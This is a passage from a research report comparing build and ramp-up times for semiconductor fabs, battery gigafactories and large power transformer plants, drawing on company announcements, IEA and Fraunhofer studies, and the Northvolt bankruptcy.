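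TSMC's second fabs in Arizona and Kumamoto may be easier to compare, because TSMC has chosen a 3-nanometre process for both. It had started building the Kumamoto fab by January 2026 and plans volume production there in 2028, at least 24 months after construction began. The plan has already changed once. In January Wei said the technology would depend on customers' needs, and by April he had decided on 3 nanometres.

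### Fabs that waited for customers or money

Other companies' recent fabs have had longer delays than TSMC's, often for reasons that have little to do with construction. The table gives the dates the companies had announced by early 2026.

| Site | Construction start | First target for production | Later date | Likely main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Arizona | September 2021 | 2024 | Late 2025 | New process took longer |
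| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2022 | Second half of 2024 | 2026 | Too few customers |
| Intel, Ohio | September 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 | Weak demand and finance |
| Micron, Idaho | 2023 | 2025 | Mid-2027 | Slump in memory prices |
| Micron, New York | January 2026 | Second half of the 2020s | About 2030 | Environmental review |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | September 2023 | 2027 | Unchanged | |

Intel's Ohio project has the longest delay, which was Intel's choice. In February 2025 the company said it was timing the opening to match market demand and what it could afford, and that summer it slowed the work again. The project's eight- or nine-year timeline is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a fab can be built.

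Samsung had a similar problem in Taylor, where it was building a large fab without a major customer. The building had been nearly complete for some time when, in July 2025, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips to be made there. The deal gave Samsung a reason to finish installing the tools.

Intel's Arizona fab comes closer to showing how long construction takes. Intel broke ground in September 2021 and declared the fab operational in October 2025, 49 months later, which is slightly longer than TSMC's first fab nearby took. TSMC was copying a process that already worked in Taiwan, but Intel was introducing a new one, 18A, and would have gained little from finishing the fab before 18A was ready.

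Micron has had one fab delayed by the market and another by permitting. In Idaho, it held a groundbreaking ceremony in September 2022, as memory prices were collapsing, and cut its spending. Demand from AI companies later led it to bring the opening forward. In New York, Micron wanted to start construction in 2024 but had to wait for an environmental review, and it broke ground in January 2026. The New York fab is the clearest case in this group of permits delaying construction, and the whole delay came before groundbreaking.

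Of these recent fabs, Rapidus is the closest to a state programme. The Japanese government set up the company with private partners in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. It broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023 and opened its trial line 19 months later, in April 2025. By July 2025 it had made working 2-nanometre transistors with technology licensed from IBM. A newcomer with government money and no need to find customers first can evidently build a fab quickly. Getting good yields on thousands of wafers a week is much harder, and Rapidus must do that to meet its 2027 target for volume production.

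A government at war, or preparing for one, would order the chips and pay for the fab itself, so delays like Ohio's, where the fab waited for demand, should disappear with or without AI. The delays in Arizona's tool installation would remain, because the government would need the same installers. Excluding fabs that waited for demand, recent fabs outside Taiwan have taken about 30 to 50 months from groundbreaking to volume production.

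Money can delay a project even for a rich company. TSMC has told officials in Texas that a property tax abatement would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab there, Hindustan Times reported. Announced totals are a poor guide to what companies will build, or when. At the ceremony for the fifth Arizona phase, President Trump repeatedly said that TSMC would spend $365 billion, but AP reported that the company confirmed only $265 billion and had no timeline for spending it.

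### Wei's estimates and Terafab

Wei's 2026 estimates cover different things. In April, he estimated two to three years for a single fab, plus one to two for the ramp-up. Three months later, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that a new technology such as A14 takes five to seven years, including developing the process, building the capacity and ramping it up. He also said a customer needs about five years to move to a new chipmaker, because it has to learn the technology and test its designs before anyone prepares the capacity.

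The Arizona fabs are slower than the first of these estimates if building a fab includes everything up to volume production. The first fab took about three and a half years and the second will take more than four and a half. TSMC builds faster in Taiwan. Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC was adding a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2027. That is at most 14 months later, so TSMC had either started work long before he mentioned the fab or already had a building.

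The longer estimate matters for a state starting from nothing. TSMC had already developed the processes for its Arizona fabs in Taiwan, so the dates above leave out that stage. A country without a modern process would have to license one, as Rapidus did, or spend years developing its own. Building the fab during those years would save time, as Intel and TSMC do, but the fab can't open before the process works.

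Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a giant AI chip complex in Texas, would have to deal with all of this. Musk has said that Tesla and SpaceX would build and operate it. In October 2026 Wei confirmed that TSMC was in talks about the project, and it might sublease part of the complex.

In December 2026 Hindustan Times still described Terafab as planned. If Musk's companies broke ground in January 2027 and matched Wei's estimate, they would finish the fab between early 2029 and early 2030 and complete the ramp-up between early 2030 and early 2032. They could save time by letting TSMC run part of the fab with its existing process and engineers. Without such a partner, they would need to hire a workforce that has never worked together and join ASML's queue for EUV machines.

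## Battery gigafactories: building the plant and reaching full output

A battery gigafactory needs no machine as scarce as ASML's lithography machines, and an experienced company in China can build one in about a year. Getting every line to make good cells at full speed usually takes longer than putting up the building. A state that wanted more batteries for drones and vehicles would have to plan mainly for that ramp-up.

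### How a plant makes cells

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, the cathode and the anode, with a thin plastic separator between them. A liquid electrolyte carries lithium ions from one electrode to the other as the cell charges and discharges. The plant makes the electrodes as long coated sheets, builds cells from them, and then charges and tests every cell.

| Step | What the plant does | Typical fault |
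|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Blends powdered active material, carbon and binder into a slurry | Lumps, trapped air |
| Coating | Spreads the slurry on metal foil in a layer about a tenth of a millimetre thick | Uneven thickness, bare spots |
| Drying | Runs the foil through a long oven to drive off the solvent | Cracks, coating that peels |
| Calendering | Presses the dry coating between heavy rollers | Wrinkles, wrong density |
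| Cell assembly | Cuts the electrodes, stacks or winds them with the separator, and closes the case | Metal dust, misaligned layers |
| Filling | Injects the electrolyte in a very dry room | Dry patches, moisture |
| Formation | Charges and discharges the cell slowly for the first time | Uneven protective film |
| Ageing | Stores the cell and checks whether it holds its voltage | None of its own, but hidden faults show up here |

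Formation and ageing take the most time. Formation is the first slow charge, which takes about a day and grows a thin film on the anode that keeps the electrolyte from breaking down later. If the film is uneven, the cell wears out early. The plant then ages the cell by storing it for anything from a few days to three weeks, which reveals tiny short circuits inside it. A speck of metal from a cutting blade can cause one. The affected cell loses charge only slightly faster than its neighbours, so the difference takes days to measure.

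A new line can make working cells within weeks and still be far from commercial output, because small losses multiply. If cells can go wrong at ten points in the process and each point spoils 2 percent of the cells that reach it, only 82 percent come out good (0.98 to the tenth power). To reach 90 percent, the plant must cut the loss at each point to about 1 percent. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) puts the yield that a cell maker needs to compete today at over 90 percent.

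Finding the source of losses takes time. Ford's new cell plant in Michigan can make about 40 cells a minute, according to RTTNews' *Ford Starts U.S. Battery Production With CATL Technology* (2026). If a coating machine drifted out of adjustment at a plant running at that speed, and the fault appeared only after the cells had aged for two weeks, the plant would have made about 800,000 more cells by then. Engineers can run the line slowly to limit the waste, but then the plant makes few batteries.

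Each correction has to be tested on new cells that go through formation and ageing. If each test takes three weeks, a plant that tests corrections one at a time can try about 17 a year. Chip engineers wait months for the result of a run, so battery engineers learn faster, but battery plants also have to make a lot of product they can't sell.

Engineers can learn more from each round by trying different settings on different lines, inspecting electrodes with cameras before assembly, and using the voltage curve from formation to predict which cells will fail. AI could help with all of this, though someone would still have to check the predictions against aged cells. AI would also need records of past faults. Fraunhofer FFB, a German research centre for cell production, considers such databases crucial to a successful ramp-up. Building its own took several years of projects with battery companies,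 according to its *New white paper published*. The largest cell makers must have far better records, but they have little reason to share them.

### How long plants have taken to build

The table gives the dates for eight plants. Companies seldom publish the output of a single plant, so half of the last column is blank.

| Plant | Groundbreaking | First cells | Months between | Nameplate capacity (GWh a year) | Output reached (GWh a year) |
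|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYD, Chongqing, China | February 2019 | March 2020 | 13 | 20 | |
| Panasonic with Tesla, Nevada | June 2014 | January 2017 | 31 | 35 | About 24 in April 2019 |
| Panasonic, Kansas | November 2022 | July 2025 | 32 | 32 | |
| Ford, Michigan | 2023 | October 2026 | 34 or more | 20 | Prototype cells only |
| CATL, Erfurt, Germany | October 2019 | December 2022 | 38 | 14 | |
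| CATL, Debrecen, Hungary | 2023 | Early 2026 (plan) | 25 or more | 100, in stages | |
| Northvolt, Skellefteå, Sweden | August 2019 | December 2021 | 28 | 16 | About 1 in 2024–25 |
| ACC, Billy-Berclau, France | Early 2022 | 2023 | Up to 24 | 13 | Below plan |

The dates for first cells mark different milestones. Panasonic's date for Kansas is the start of mass production. Ford's cells are going into prototypes of a pickup truck that it plans to launch at the end of 2027, and it will begin the ramp-up next year. Northvolt's date is for a single cell, and its first deliveries to customers came in 2022.

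The Chinese plant took less than half as long as most of the Western ones. That fits the general estimates. In 2023 the IEA estimated that factories for clean energy equipment take one to three years on average to come online. Denain and Rivière say that new factories of all kinds usually take 10 to 12 months in China, at most half the time they expect in the West.

CATL's plant in Erfurt, Germany, suggests that build time depends more on location than on the company. CATL is the world's largest battery maker, yet it took 38 months from groundbreaking to first cells, longer than Northvolt took with its first cell plant, in Sweden. The pandemic slowed the work, and the state of Thuringia didn't license cell production at the site until April 2022, two and a half years after groundbreaking. CATL made its first cells eight months later.

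Many announced plants never reach construction. In 2023 the IEA found that 45 percent of the battery capacity announced in China was already under construction or had firm commitments. In the United States and Europe, companies were building less than 20 percent of the battery and electrolyser plants they had announced. Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute for innovation research, later rated European projects on 11 risk factors and ran repeated simulations with random outcomes. It estimated that companies will build 54 to 75 percent of the announced projects, which would give Europe 1,200 to 1,700 GWh of battery capacity a year by 2030. These figures measure whether companies build their plants at all, so the share that opens on the original date must be lower.

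Weak demand explains some of the cancellations. IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* lists four battery plants in Germany and the United States that companies scrapped between October 2024 and June 2025. Their combined planned capacity was 104 GWh. Svolt blamed slow sales of electric cars in Europe, and Freyr blamed market conditions and a change of strategy. Ford also cut its target for Michigan from 40 GWh to 20 GWh after scaling back its electric car plans.

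Despite all this, the world's battery manufacturing capacity more than tripled between late 2022 and late 2025, according to the IEA, which means it doubled in less than two years on average. By the end of 2025 it had passed 4,000 GWh a year, with over 80 percent in China. In 2025 capacity grew about twice as fast in percentage terms in the European Union and the United States as in China, but each has only 6 to 7 percent of the total.

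China also has idle cell plants. IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025* puts the world's installed capacity in 2024 at more than three times demand. That figure overstates real capacity, because it includes plants that are still ramping up and lines too old to compete. Even so, if the Chinese government wanted more batteries, it could start by using idle plants that already have trained staff. The United States and Europe would first have to build many of the plants they needed.

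### What a slow ramp-up costs

The IEA estimates that a cell plant can take more than five years from the start of operations to approach its nameplate output. Both of its 2026 reports give this estimate, but it comes from a single 2024 Fraunhofer study, so the reports don't confirm each other. Panasonic's Nevada plant was faster. It was running at about two thirds of its nameplate capacity 27 months after producing its first cells, and it reached 35 GWh after about three years. Panasonic had already been making cells for Tesla in Japan for years.

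To see how much the speed of yield improvement matters, suppose two plants open on the same day, each with lines that can start 20 GWh of cells a year. Yield at both plants begins at 30 percent and rises at a steady rate to 90 percent, which takes an experienced company one year and a newcomer three.

If both plants ran at full speed from the first day, the experienced one would make 48 GWh of good cells in three years and the newcomer 36, but each would throw away 70 percent of its cells at first. Suppose instead that each plant starts its lines at a tenth of full speed and reaches full speed on the day it reaches 90 percent yield. Its output of good cells at any moment is then 20 GWh a year times its speed, as a fraction of full speed, times its yield.

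| Good cells made (GWh) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced company, full speed throughout | 12 | 18 | 18 | 48 |
| Newcomer, full speed throughout | 8 | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| Experienced company, speed rises with yield | 7.5 | 18 | 18 | 43.5 |
| Newcomer, speed rises with yield | 2.1 | 6.7 | 13.7 | 22.5 |

Under the second assumption, the newcomer makes about half as many cells as the experienced company, although both plants took equally long to build and both produce 18 GWh a year by the end. The experienced company could open its plant 14 months after the newcomer and still match the newcomer's total at the end of the third year, so having people who can run the plant matters more than finishing the building a year early.

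The newcomer also spends more. It starts 33 GWh of cells to get 22.5 GWh of good ones, so it buys 47 percent more material than the good cells need, while the experienced company buys 17 percent more. Materials make up most of the cost of a cell, so a private company in the newcomer's position can run out of money before it learns to make cells well.

### What happened to Northvolt

That is roughly what happened to Northvolt, which former Tesla managers founded in Sweden in 2016 to give Europe a battery maker of its own. Its main plant, Northvolt Ett, is in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden. The first stage was to make 16 GWh a year, and Northvolt planned another 30 GWh there. According to ABI Research, the company had $50 billion in orders.

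| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | Building work starts in Skellefteå |
| December 2021 | First cell |
| June 2024 | BMW cancels a contract worth about $2 billion |
| September 2024 | Northvolt drops the 30 GWh expansion and cuts 1,600 of 7,000 jobs |
| November 2024 | Bankruptcy filing in the United States |
| March 2025 | Bankruptcy in Sweden |
| June 2025 | Production stops |
| August 2025 | Lyten, an American battery company, agrees to buy most of the assets |
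| February 2026 | Lyten completes the purchase of the Swedish plants |
| Early 2027 | Lyten plans to deliver its first cells from Skellefteå |

Northvolt built the plant in a normal time for Europe but never got far with the ramp-up. It struggled to raise output past 1 GWh a year, according to Benchmark Minerals' *What does Northvolt's bankruptcy mean for Europe's battery ambitions?*. When the company went bankrupt, Fortune (2025) reported that it had said in 2024 that it hoped to make just over 1 GWh in 2025, the fourth year after the first cell. That output would have been enough for 20,000 cars, or about 6 percent of the plant's nameplate capacity.

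Poor yield was a large part of the trouble. Industry sources told Energy-Storage.news that Northvolt at times scrapped half or more of its cells (*‘A win for Transatlantic relations’ but a ‘big loss’ for creditors*). Craig Douglas of the venture capital firm World Fund told Fortune (2025) that Northvolt kept expanding into new countries before it knew what its first plant could do. It planned factories in Germany and Canada, ran a battery pack plant in Poland, and tried to make its own cathode material in Skellefteå while it was still learning to make cells. Because of late deliveries, BMW left and the truck maker Scania, a large customer, had to look for other suppliers.

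These problems made each other worse. Low yield used up cash and delayed deliveries, and the delays drove off customers whose payments would have covered the cost of learning. The new projects took engineers and money from the first plant. Douglas was judging in hindsight, and we can't know how Northvolt would have done without the expansion. Still, the company reached the same conclusion in September 2024, when it gave up the cathode plans and the larger site to concentrate on cells.

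Output then improved, according to the people running and buying the plant. Matthias Arleth, in charge of operations during the bankruptcy, said the plant had made 30,000 cells a week with only 800 people and very little scrap. Lyten's chief executive, Dan Cook, told Reuters that yields had reached the 90 percent range and that he expected a short ramp-up (*Northvolt ramped up production of quality batteries before halting operations*). Both men had an interest in making the plant look good, since Arleth was helping to sell it and Cook was raising money to buy it.

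By their figures, the plant was still far below full output. If each cell held half a kilowatt-hour, a typical size for a truck cell, 30,000 cells a week comes to about 0.8 GWh a year, or 5 percent of nameplate capacity. A 90 percent yield is also easier to reach on a small, carefully watched flow of cells than on every line at full speed. Northvolt had taken about three and a half years from its first cell to reach this point, longer than the newcomer in the example took to finish its whole ramp-up.

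Northvolt's Skellefteå plant ran out of money just as its cells were improving. *Lyten acquires Northvolt's assets in Sweden and Germany*, by Ackordscentralen, the insolvency firm that handled the bankruptcy, describes the plant as having no cash at all. Scania's support kept it going for part of the spring of 2025. According to etn.se's *Lyten har köpt Northvolt*, Arleth maintains that the plant became ready to raise its output shortly after the bankruptcy. A government preparing for war would presumably have kept paying, and by his account it would have owned a working plant by that summer.

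### The restart in Skellefteå

The restart is taking longer than Lyten expected. When it completed the purchase in February 2026, it planned to make commercial cells in the second half of the year and to hire more than 600 people within 12 months, according to Evertiq's *Lyten completes acquisition of Northvolt Sweden* (2026). By the end of October it had about 300 employees, most of them from Northvolt, and hoped to have about 600 during 2027. Evertiq's *Lyten söker partner för katodtillverkning i Skellefteå* (2026) put the first deliveries in early 2027.

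That would be more than a year and a half after production stopped, although the building and machines were already there. The sale took up the first eight months, and Lyten then had to rehire staff and restart the lines one at a time. An idle cell plant loses many of the people who know how it works, so a state could not count on mothballing one and restarting it quickly.

Lyten may not succeed either. It makes small quantities of lithium-sulphur batteries, a less mature type than lithium-ion, in California, and has never run a large lithium-ion plant. In August 2026 Frederic Hauge, founder of the Norwegian battery company Morrow, strongly criticised Lyten's technology, customer contracts and financing, according to Evertiq's *Hård kritik mot Lyten* (2026). Hauge was not a neutral observer, because Lyten was trying to buy Morrow out of bankruptcy at the time, but he knew the battery business.

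### Newcomers and experienced builders

Northvolt, which people often cite as proof that newcomers can't make batteries at scale, is only one company, and it made the job harder by doing so much at once. Other newcomers have also struggled, though less dramatically. ACC, a joint venture of Stellantis, Mercedes and the battery maker Saft, planned to finish ramping up its first 13 GWh in France by the end of 2024. Reutner (2026) reported in April that the ramp-up was still slower than planned and that ACC had shelved its plants in Germany and Italy. Verkor, another French newcomer, opened a 16 GWh plant in Dunkirk in December 2025 and was still testing it in spring 2026.

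Tesla is a more telling case, because it had shared a plant with Panasonic since 2017 and was never short of customers for its cells. In 2020 it aimed to be making 100 GWh of its own cells a year by 2022. According to the IEA, Tesla first produced them at large scale in 2023, and its in-house output is still limited. Companies based in North America, mainly Tesla, owned over 35 percent of American nameplate capacity in 2025, excluding joint ventures with Asian makers, but produced only about 3 percent of the batteries in the electric vehicles sold that year. Panasonic supplied over 40 percent of the batteries in American-built electric cars.

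Experienced battery makers also struggle to reach planned output when they build abroad. A white paper by Fraunhofer, whose institutes do applied research for German industry, found that European cell output was far behind what companies had announced, both at newcomers' plants and at those of established Asian makers. The IEA attributes this to a shortage of specialised workers and of equipment makers close enough to repair a machine immediately. In China, when a coating line breaks down, the people who built it can often get to the plant the same day.

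The evidence suggests that experience has little effect on construction time but greatly speeds up the ramp-up. Northvolt finished its plant faster than CATL did in Germany and Panasonic did in Nevada. But Panasonic was making about 24 GWh a year in Nevada just over two years after its first cells, while Northvolt was making less than 1 GWh after three. The sample is small and the companies made different kinds of cell, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a faster ramp-up by experienced companies is consistent with the IEA's and Fraunhofer's other findings.

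Denain and Rivière are more optimistic about staffing. They estimate that most jobs in a robot factory don't require very advanced skills, so a company could train its workers during the year that construction takes. This may be true of robot assembly, but in a cell plant the scarce workers are the engineers who diagnose faults, and they learn mostly on lines that are already running.

A state without such engineers can bring them in from a foreign partner. Ford owns its Michigan plant but licenses technology from CATL, and it expects the licence to speed up its own learning. Panasonic's joint plant with Tesla gave similar help to American car making. Such arrangements depend on the goodwill of the foreign partner and its government. American politicians have already criticised Ford for working with a Chinese company, and a war or trade dispute could lead the foreign side to withdraw its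 help.

### Cathode material

A finished cell plant also needs a steady supply of cathode material. According to the IEA, this material accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the cost of a nickel-based cell and 25 to 30 percent of the cost of a cheaper iron phosphate cell. Northvolt wanted to make its own but gave up. Lyten imports it from China and South Korea and is looking for an experienced partner to produce it in Skellefteå, since it does not plan to do so alone.

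Most Western plants have the same weakness. The IEA calculates that over 70 percent of the electric car batteries used outside China in 2024 could not have been made without Chinese cells or components. In October 2025 China announced export controls on more of these materials and on the machines and know-how for making them, then suspended the new controls for a year. A country that built cell plants to arm itself against China would also need its own cathode plants, which would take time to build and bring to full output.

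Drones need much less battery capacity than cars do. A small attack drone's battery holds roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so 1 GWh would be enough for five million drones, about twice as many as Ukraine has been making in a year. Northvolt's output was too low for it to survive as a car supplier, but the same output would be plenty for a drone programme. The plant would have to make a different kind of cell, because a drone needs a lot of power from a light battery, and it would still have to raise its yield. But a state that wanted only drones could build one small plant or take over a few lines in an existing one.

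## Large power transformers and other grid equipment: lead times of two to four years

Every new fab or gigafactory needs a grid connection, and the transformer is often the part that takes longest to arrive. *Making the connection* (2025), a study of the equipment market by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, reports that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, about 29 months, for a power transformer in the second quarter of 2025. In the example schedule for an American fab, the first machines arrive 14 months after groundbreaking. If the fab needed its full power supply by then, the owner would have to order the transformer 15 months before groundbreaking, about a month before design and permitting begin.

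### What a large power transformer is

A transformer has two copper coils, called windings, around a steel core. Alternating current in one winding magnetises the core first one way and then the other, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second winding. The two voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns, so a transformer that lowers 345 kilovolts (kV) to 138 kV has 2.5 times as many turns on its high-voltage side.

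Grid operators send power over long distances at high voltage because a tenfold increase in voltage cuts the current to a tenth and the heat lost in the wires to a hundredth. A generator step-up transformer raises the voltage at the power plant. Transformers at substations lower it in stages, and small distribution transformers on poles or in street cabinets lower it a final time before it reaches homes.

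In *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014), the U.S. Department of Energy defines a large transformer as one that can carry at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 100 megawatts. The U.S. International Trade Commission uses a threshold of 60 MVA. In 2011, a 500 MVA unit that steps 345 kV down to 138 kV weighed about 300 tonnes and cost around $4 million before transport and installation.

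Few large power transformers share a design. The department cites an industry estimate of about 1.3 transformers built per design. Designs vary because utilities run their grids at different voltages and serve different loads. Designers also have to weigh the cost of more copper and steel against the electricity the transformer would waste over decades of service, and keep it small enough for the roads and railways on its route.

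This variety slows production as well as design. A large manufacturer suggested that standard designs could raise output at its existing plants "by a significant factor", according to NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024), a draft report by a council of executives that advises the US president on infrastructure. AI could probably design custom transformers much faster than engineers do today, but workers would still have to build something slightly different each time. A government could get the benefit of standard designs simply by requiring them.

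### How a factory makes one

Vir (2024), in *Reliable Manufacturing Process*, describes how transformers are built at Prolec GE Waukesha, an American manufacturer where he runs engineering. Workers build the core from grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetises easily in one direction and wastes little energy. They cut thin sheets to shape and stack them into columns. Rough edges or gaps between the sheets would increase energy losses, and a loosely clamped core would hum.

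Other workers wind the coils from copper conductor wrapped in paper. The strands must swap positions at set points along the coil so that they share the current evenly. The coil must be tight and exactly the right size, and much of this work is done by hand. Cranes then lower the finished coils onto the core, and workers close the top of the core and connect the leads.

Paper insulation absorbs moisture from the air and can fail at high voltage when damp. Workers therefore dry the assembly in a chamber, using heat, vacuum and a hot vapour, until less than 0.5 percent water remains. The steel tank must be ready by the time drying ends, because the paper starts to absorb moisture again as soon as it leaves the chamber. Workers put the assembly in the tank, fill it with oil under vacuum and let it stand before they test it. The full-voltage tests come after the transformer is complete, so a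 hidden fault in a winding can mean taking the whole machine apart.

After the tests, workers drain the oil and remove the radiators and the bushings (the insulated terminals that connect the transformer to the power lines). The rest may still weigh two or three times as much as the heaviest load a railway normally carries. It travels on a special railcar, of which North America has only about 30, or on a road trailer with dozens of wheels. Moving it by road requires a permit from every state along the route, and officials may want to inspect the bridges first.

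### Lead times since 2021

Before the pandemic, buyers waited 30 to 60 weeks for a transformer, depending on its size and whether the maker had built the design before, according to the American trade magazine POWER. Most later figures come from Wood Mackenzie. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by its analysts Chopra and Boucher, gives averages for 2021 and 2024. *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, published a little later by their colleague Schwartz, puts the average over two quarters at about 150 weeks.

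| Period | Average lead time for power transformers (weeks) |
|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 30 to 60 |
| 2021 | About 50 |
| 2024 | About 120, then about 150 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 138 (generator step-up units 148) |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 (generator step-up units 143) |

Some press reports give 144 weeks for the step-up units in the last row.

Some lead times reported in 2026 are much longer. Analysts at the accounting firm PwC cited lead times of up to four years for high-capacity units, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) gives 48 to 60 months for large power transformers in Europe and up to 60 months in some North American cases.

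These figures describe the worst cases, so they don't show that the wait has grown since 2024. Chopra and Boucher's average for 2024 was 120 weeks, but the range was 80 to 210 weeks, or up to about four years. NIAC reported waits of two to four years that year, and one American factory was quoting five. Wood Mackenzie groups transformers by type rather than size, so its averages include smaller units that arrive sooner. A buyer could reasonably plan on two and a half years for a mid-sized unit and four years for the very largest.

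Lead times for distribution transformers, unlike those for large power transformers, have fallen. Cuthrell (2025), in *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows*, reports that the average dropped from more than 100 weeks in 2023 to 30 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. These transformers are small and mass-produced, so a factory can make more by adding a shift. Utilities had also stockpiled pole-mounted units in 2022 and 2023 and then bought fewer. Long lead times can therefore fall by two thirds in about two years if the product is simple and buyers stop stockpiling it.

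### Factory time and backlog

Vir puts the typical production cycle at 20 to 80 days but doesn't say which sizes this covers. The largest units presumably take at least 80 days, which is close to the three months that Binder uses. The Department of Energy wrote that a large transformer takes more than six months to manufacture. That probably includes design and the wait for materials, since a high-voltage bushing alone could take five months to arrive. But in 2010, soon after the financial crisis, the quickest American deliveries took only five months from order to arrival.

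| What the period covers | Weeks | Share of a 128-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the factory (80 days) | 11 | 9% |
| Quickest American deliveries in 2010 | 22 | 17% |
| Manufacture, by the Department of Energy's estimate | 26 or more | 20% or more |
| Average lead time in 2021 | 50 | 39% |

The 50-week lead time of 2021 already included some queueing, so at least 78 weeks of the 128-week lead time, or 61 percent, are backlog. On the Department of Energy's estimate, the backlog is about 100 weeks, or 80 percent. Part of this wait is for steel and bushings rather than for a place in the transformer factory.

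A backlog can last for years after supply catches up with demand. Suppose a plant finishes 100 transformers a year and has 200 orders waiting, so a new customer waits two years. If customers keep ordering 100 a year, output matches demand, but the wait stays at two years indefinitely. If the plant raises its output to 125 a year, the wait drops immediately to 1.6 years, but the backlog shrinks by only 25 orders a year and takes eight years to clear. If it doubles its output to 200, the wait drops immediately to one year and the backlog clears in two years.

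If AI halved the factory time from 11 weeks to about five and a half, a single customer would save less than six weeks out of 128. The faster work would help far more if it let the winding machines and drying chambers handle twice as many transformers a year, as in the last case, but the plant would then also need twice as much steel, copper and bushings.

### Why the queue has lasted

American demand for power transformers rose 116 percent between 2019 and 2025, and demand for generator step-up units rose 274 percent, according to Wood Mackenzie. Wind and solar farms account for much of the growth in demand for step-up units. NIAC calculates that 5,000 megawatts of solar panels, running at 18 percent of capacity on average, produce as much energy in a year as a 1,000-megawatt conventional plant running at 90 percent, so the solar farms need about five times the transformer capacity. Data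 centres and the replacement of old units add to demand.

Some orders may never lead to a working substation. ESS News reports that developers are paying a premium for production slots before they have settled on a site. If many of those projects fall through, the queue is shorter than it looks, but manufacturers don't know which orders to disregard.

Electrical steel is hard to get in the United States, where only Cleveland-Cliffs makes the grain-oriented kind. Prices roughly doubled after January 2020. A 50 percent tariff on imported steel has led transformer makers to buy finished cores from Canada and Mexico, which are exempt. Cuthrell reports that monthly imports of cores rose from $10 million in 2018 to over $40 million in 2025. Making more steel would require new production lines. Fayyaz says these take years to commission and that steelmakers won't build them unless they can count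 on long-term demand. Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske add in *Mind the gap* that copper wire suitable for windings is also scarce. Only a few suppliers in the world make high-voltage bushings or the on-load tap changers that adjust a transformer's voltage while it is running, and a late delivery of either holds up an otherwise finished transformer.

Skilled winders are scarce too. Manufacturers told NIAC that a lack of workers was one of the largest obstacles to raising output. Winders need long training, and some plants are in rural areas with few people to hire. An AI system could plan the training and might one day guide robots through the winding, but today's winding machines still need people to place the conductor and check the result.

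Fayyaz puts the average utilisation of large-transformer plants worldwide at about 70 percent, which is low for an industry with such long order queues. If floor space were the main limit, the plants would be full, so the shortage of workers and parts probably matters more. Running the same plants at 90 percent would raise output by 29 percent without new buildings. But the average includes Asian plants with short queues, so Western plants may have less spare capacity.

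Manufacturers also remember that some of them added capacity during the American housing boom of 2004 to 2007 and suffered badly when demand collapsed in 2008. Chopra and Boucher write that a transformer maker can take decades to break even on an investment. Schwartz found that profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020, so a maker with a full order book does well without taking the risk of expanding.

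Hitachi Energy, one of the largest manufacturers, plans to spend $6 billion on new capacity by 2027, but its chief executive told S&P Global that it invests only where its backlog or a customer agreement secures the output. Manufacturers told NIAC that European utilities have signed purchase commitments of five to ten years and reserved much of the available capacity. Most American utilities buy without long-term contracts. NIAC wants the government to act as buyer of last resort when orders fall, which would remove much of the risk of adding capacity. The manufacturers it heard from would gain from this policy, but the record of 2008 supports their account.

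Patrick Tarver, who owns a small brokerage, disputes that transformers are scarce. He says in POWER's *Transformers in 2026* that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings. He blames long waits on utilities, whose lists of approved suppliers exclude factories with spare capacity. Tarver earns a commission on what he sells, and one broker's orders can't show that thousands of buyers could get transformers as quickly. But his claim is consistent with the 70 percent utilisation, and the Department of Energy found that a utility can take several years to approve a new supplier. A government could approve more suppliers quickly if it accepted a higher risk of transformer failures.

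### New transformer plants

Opening a new transformer plant takes about as long as waiting for a transformer to be delivered. Siemens Energy had decided by May 2024 to make large transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, and expects to start production there in early 2027, at least 32 months later. It first budgeted $150 million for the plant, and ESS News puts the commitment at $421 million by 2026. In 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million plant in South Boston, Virginia, which should be the largest American factory for large power transformers by 2028. Neither date includes the time needed to ramp up production.

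Manufacturers are also expanding existing plants, according to POWER. Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million in Georgia to raise output by 70 percent, and Hitachi Energy is spending 270 million Canadian dollars in Quebec to nearly triple its output of large transformers. The Korean company HD Hyundai Electric, which has built transformers in Montgomery, Alabama, since 2011, aimed to increase its American production by 30 percent by 2026.

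Transformer plants cost little compared with chip fabs. Wood Mackenzie counts nearly $1.8 billion of announced investment in transformer plants for the North American market since 2023, about 15 percent of the $12 billion that TSMC first announced for a single fab in Arizona. Cuthrell reports that Wood Mackenzie expects these plants, together with weaker demand from wind and solar, to cut the American shortfall of power transformers from 30 percent in 2025 to 5 percent by 2030. It expects the shortfall of generator step-up units to fall from 47 percent to 14 percent. A government that wanted to go faster could easily pay for more factories, but would find it harder to supply them with winders, steel and bushings.

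An earlier wave of building did little to make the United States self-sufficient. Between 2010 and 2013, companies opened or expanded four plants there, including Hyundai's in Alabama and one in Memphis that Mitsubishi later sold to Hyosung. American factories met about 15 percent of domestic demand for units of 60 MVA or more in 2010. In 2024 NIAC put the domestic share for large power transformers at about 20 percent. NIAC hopes to reach 50 percent by 2029, which would require several more plants the size of those in Charlotte or South Boston to be running at full output by then.

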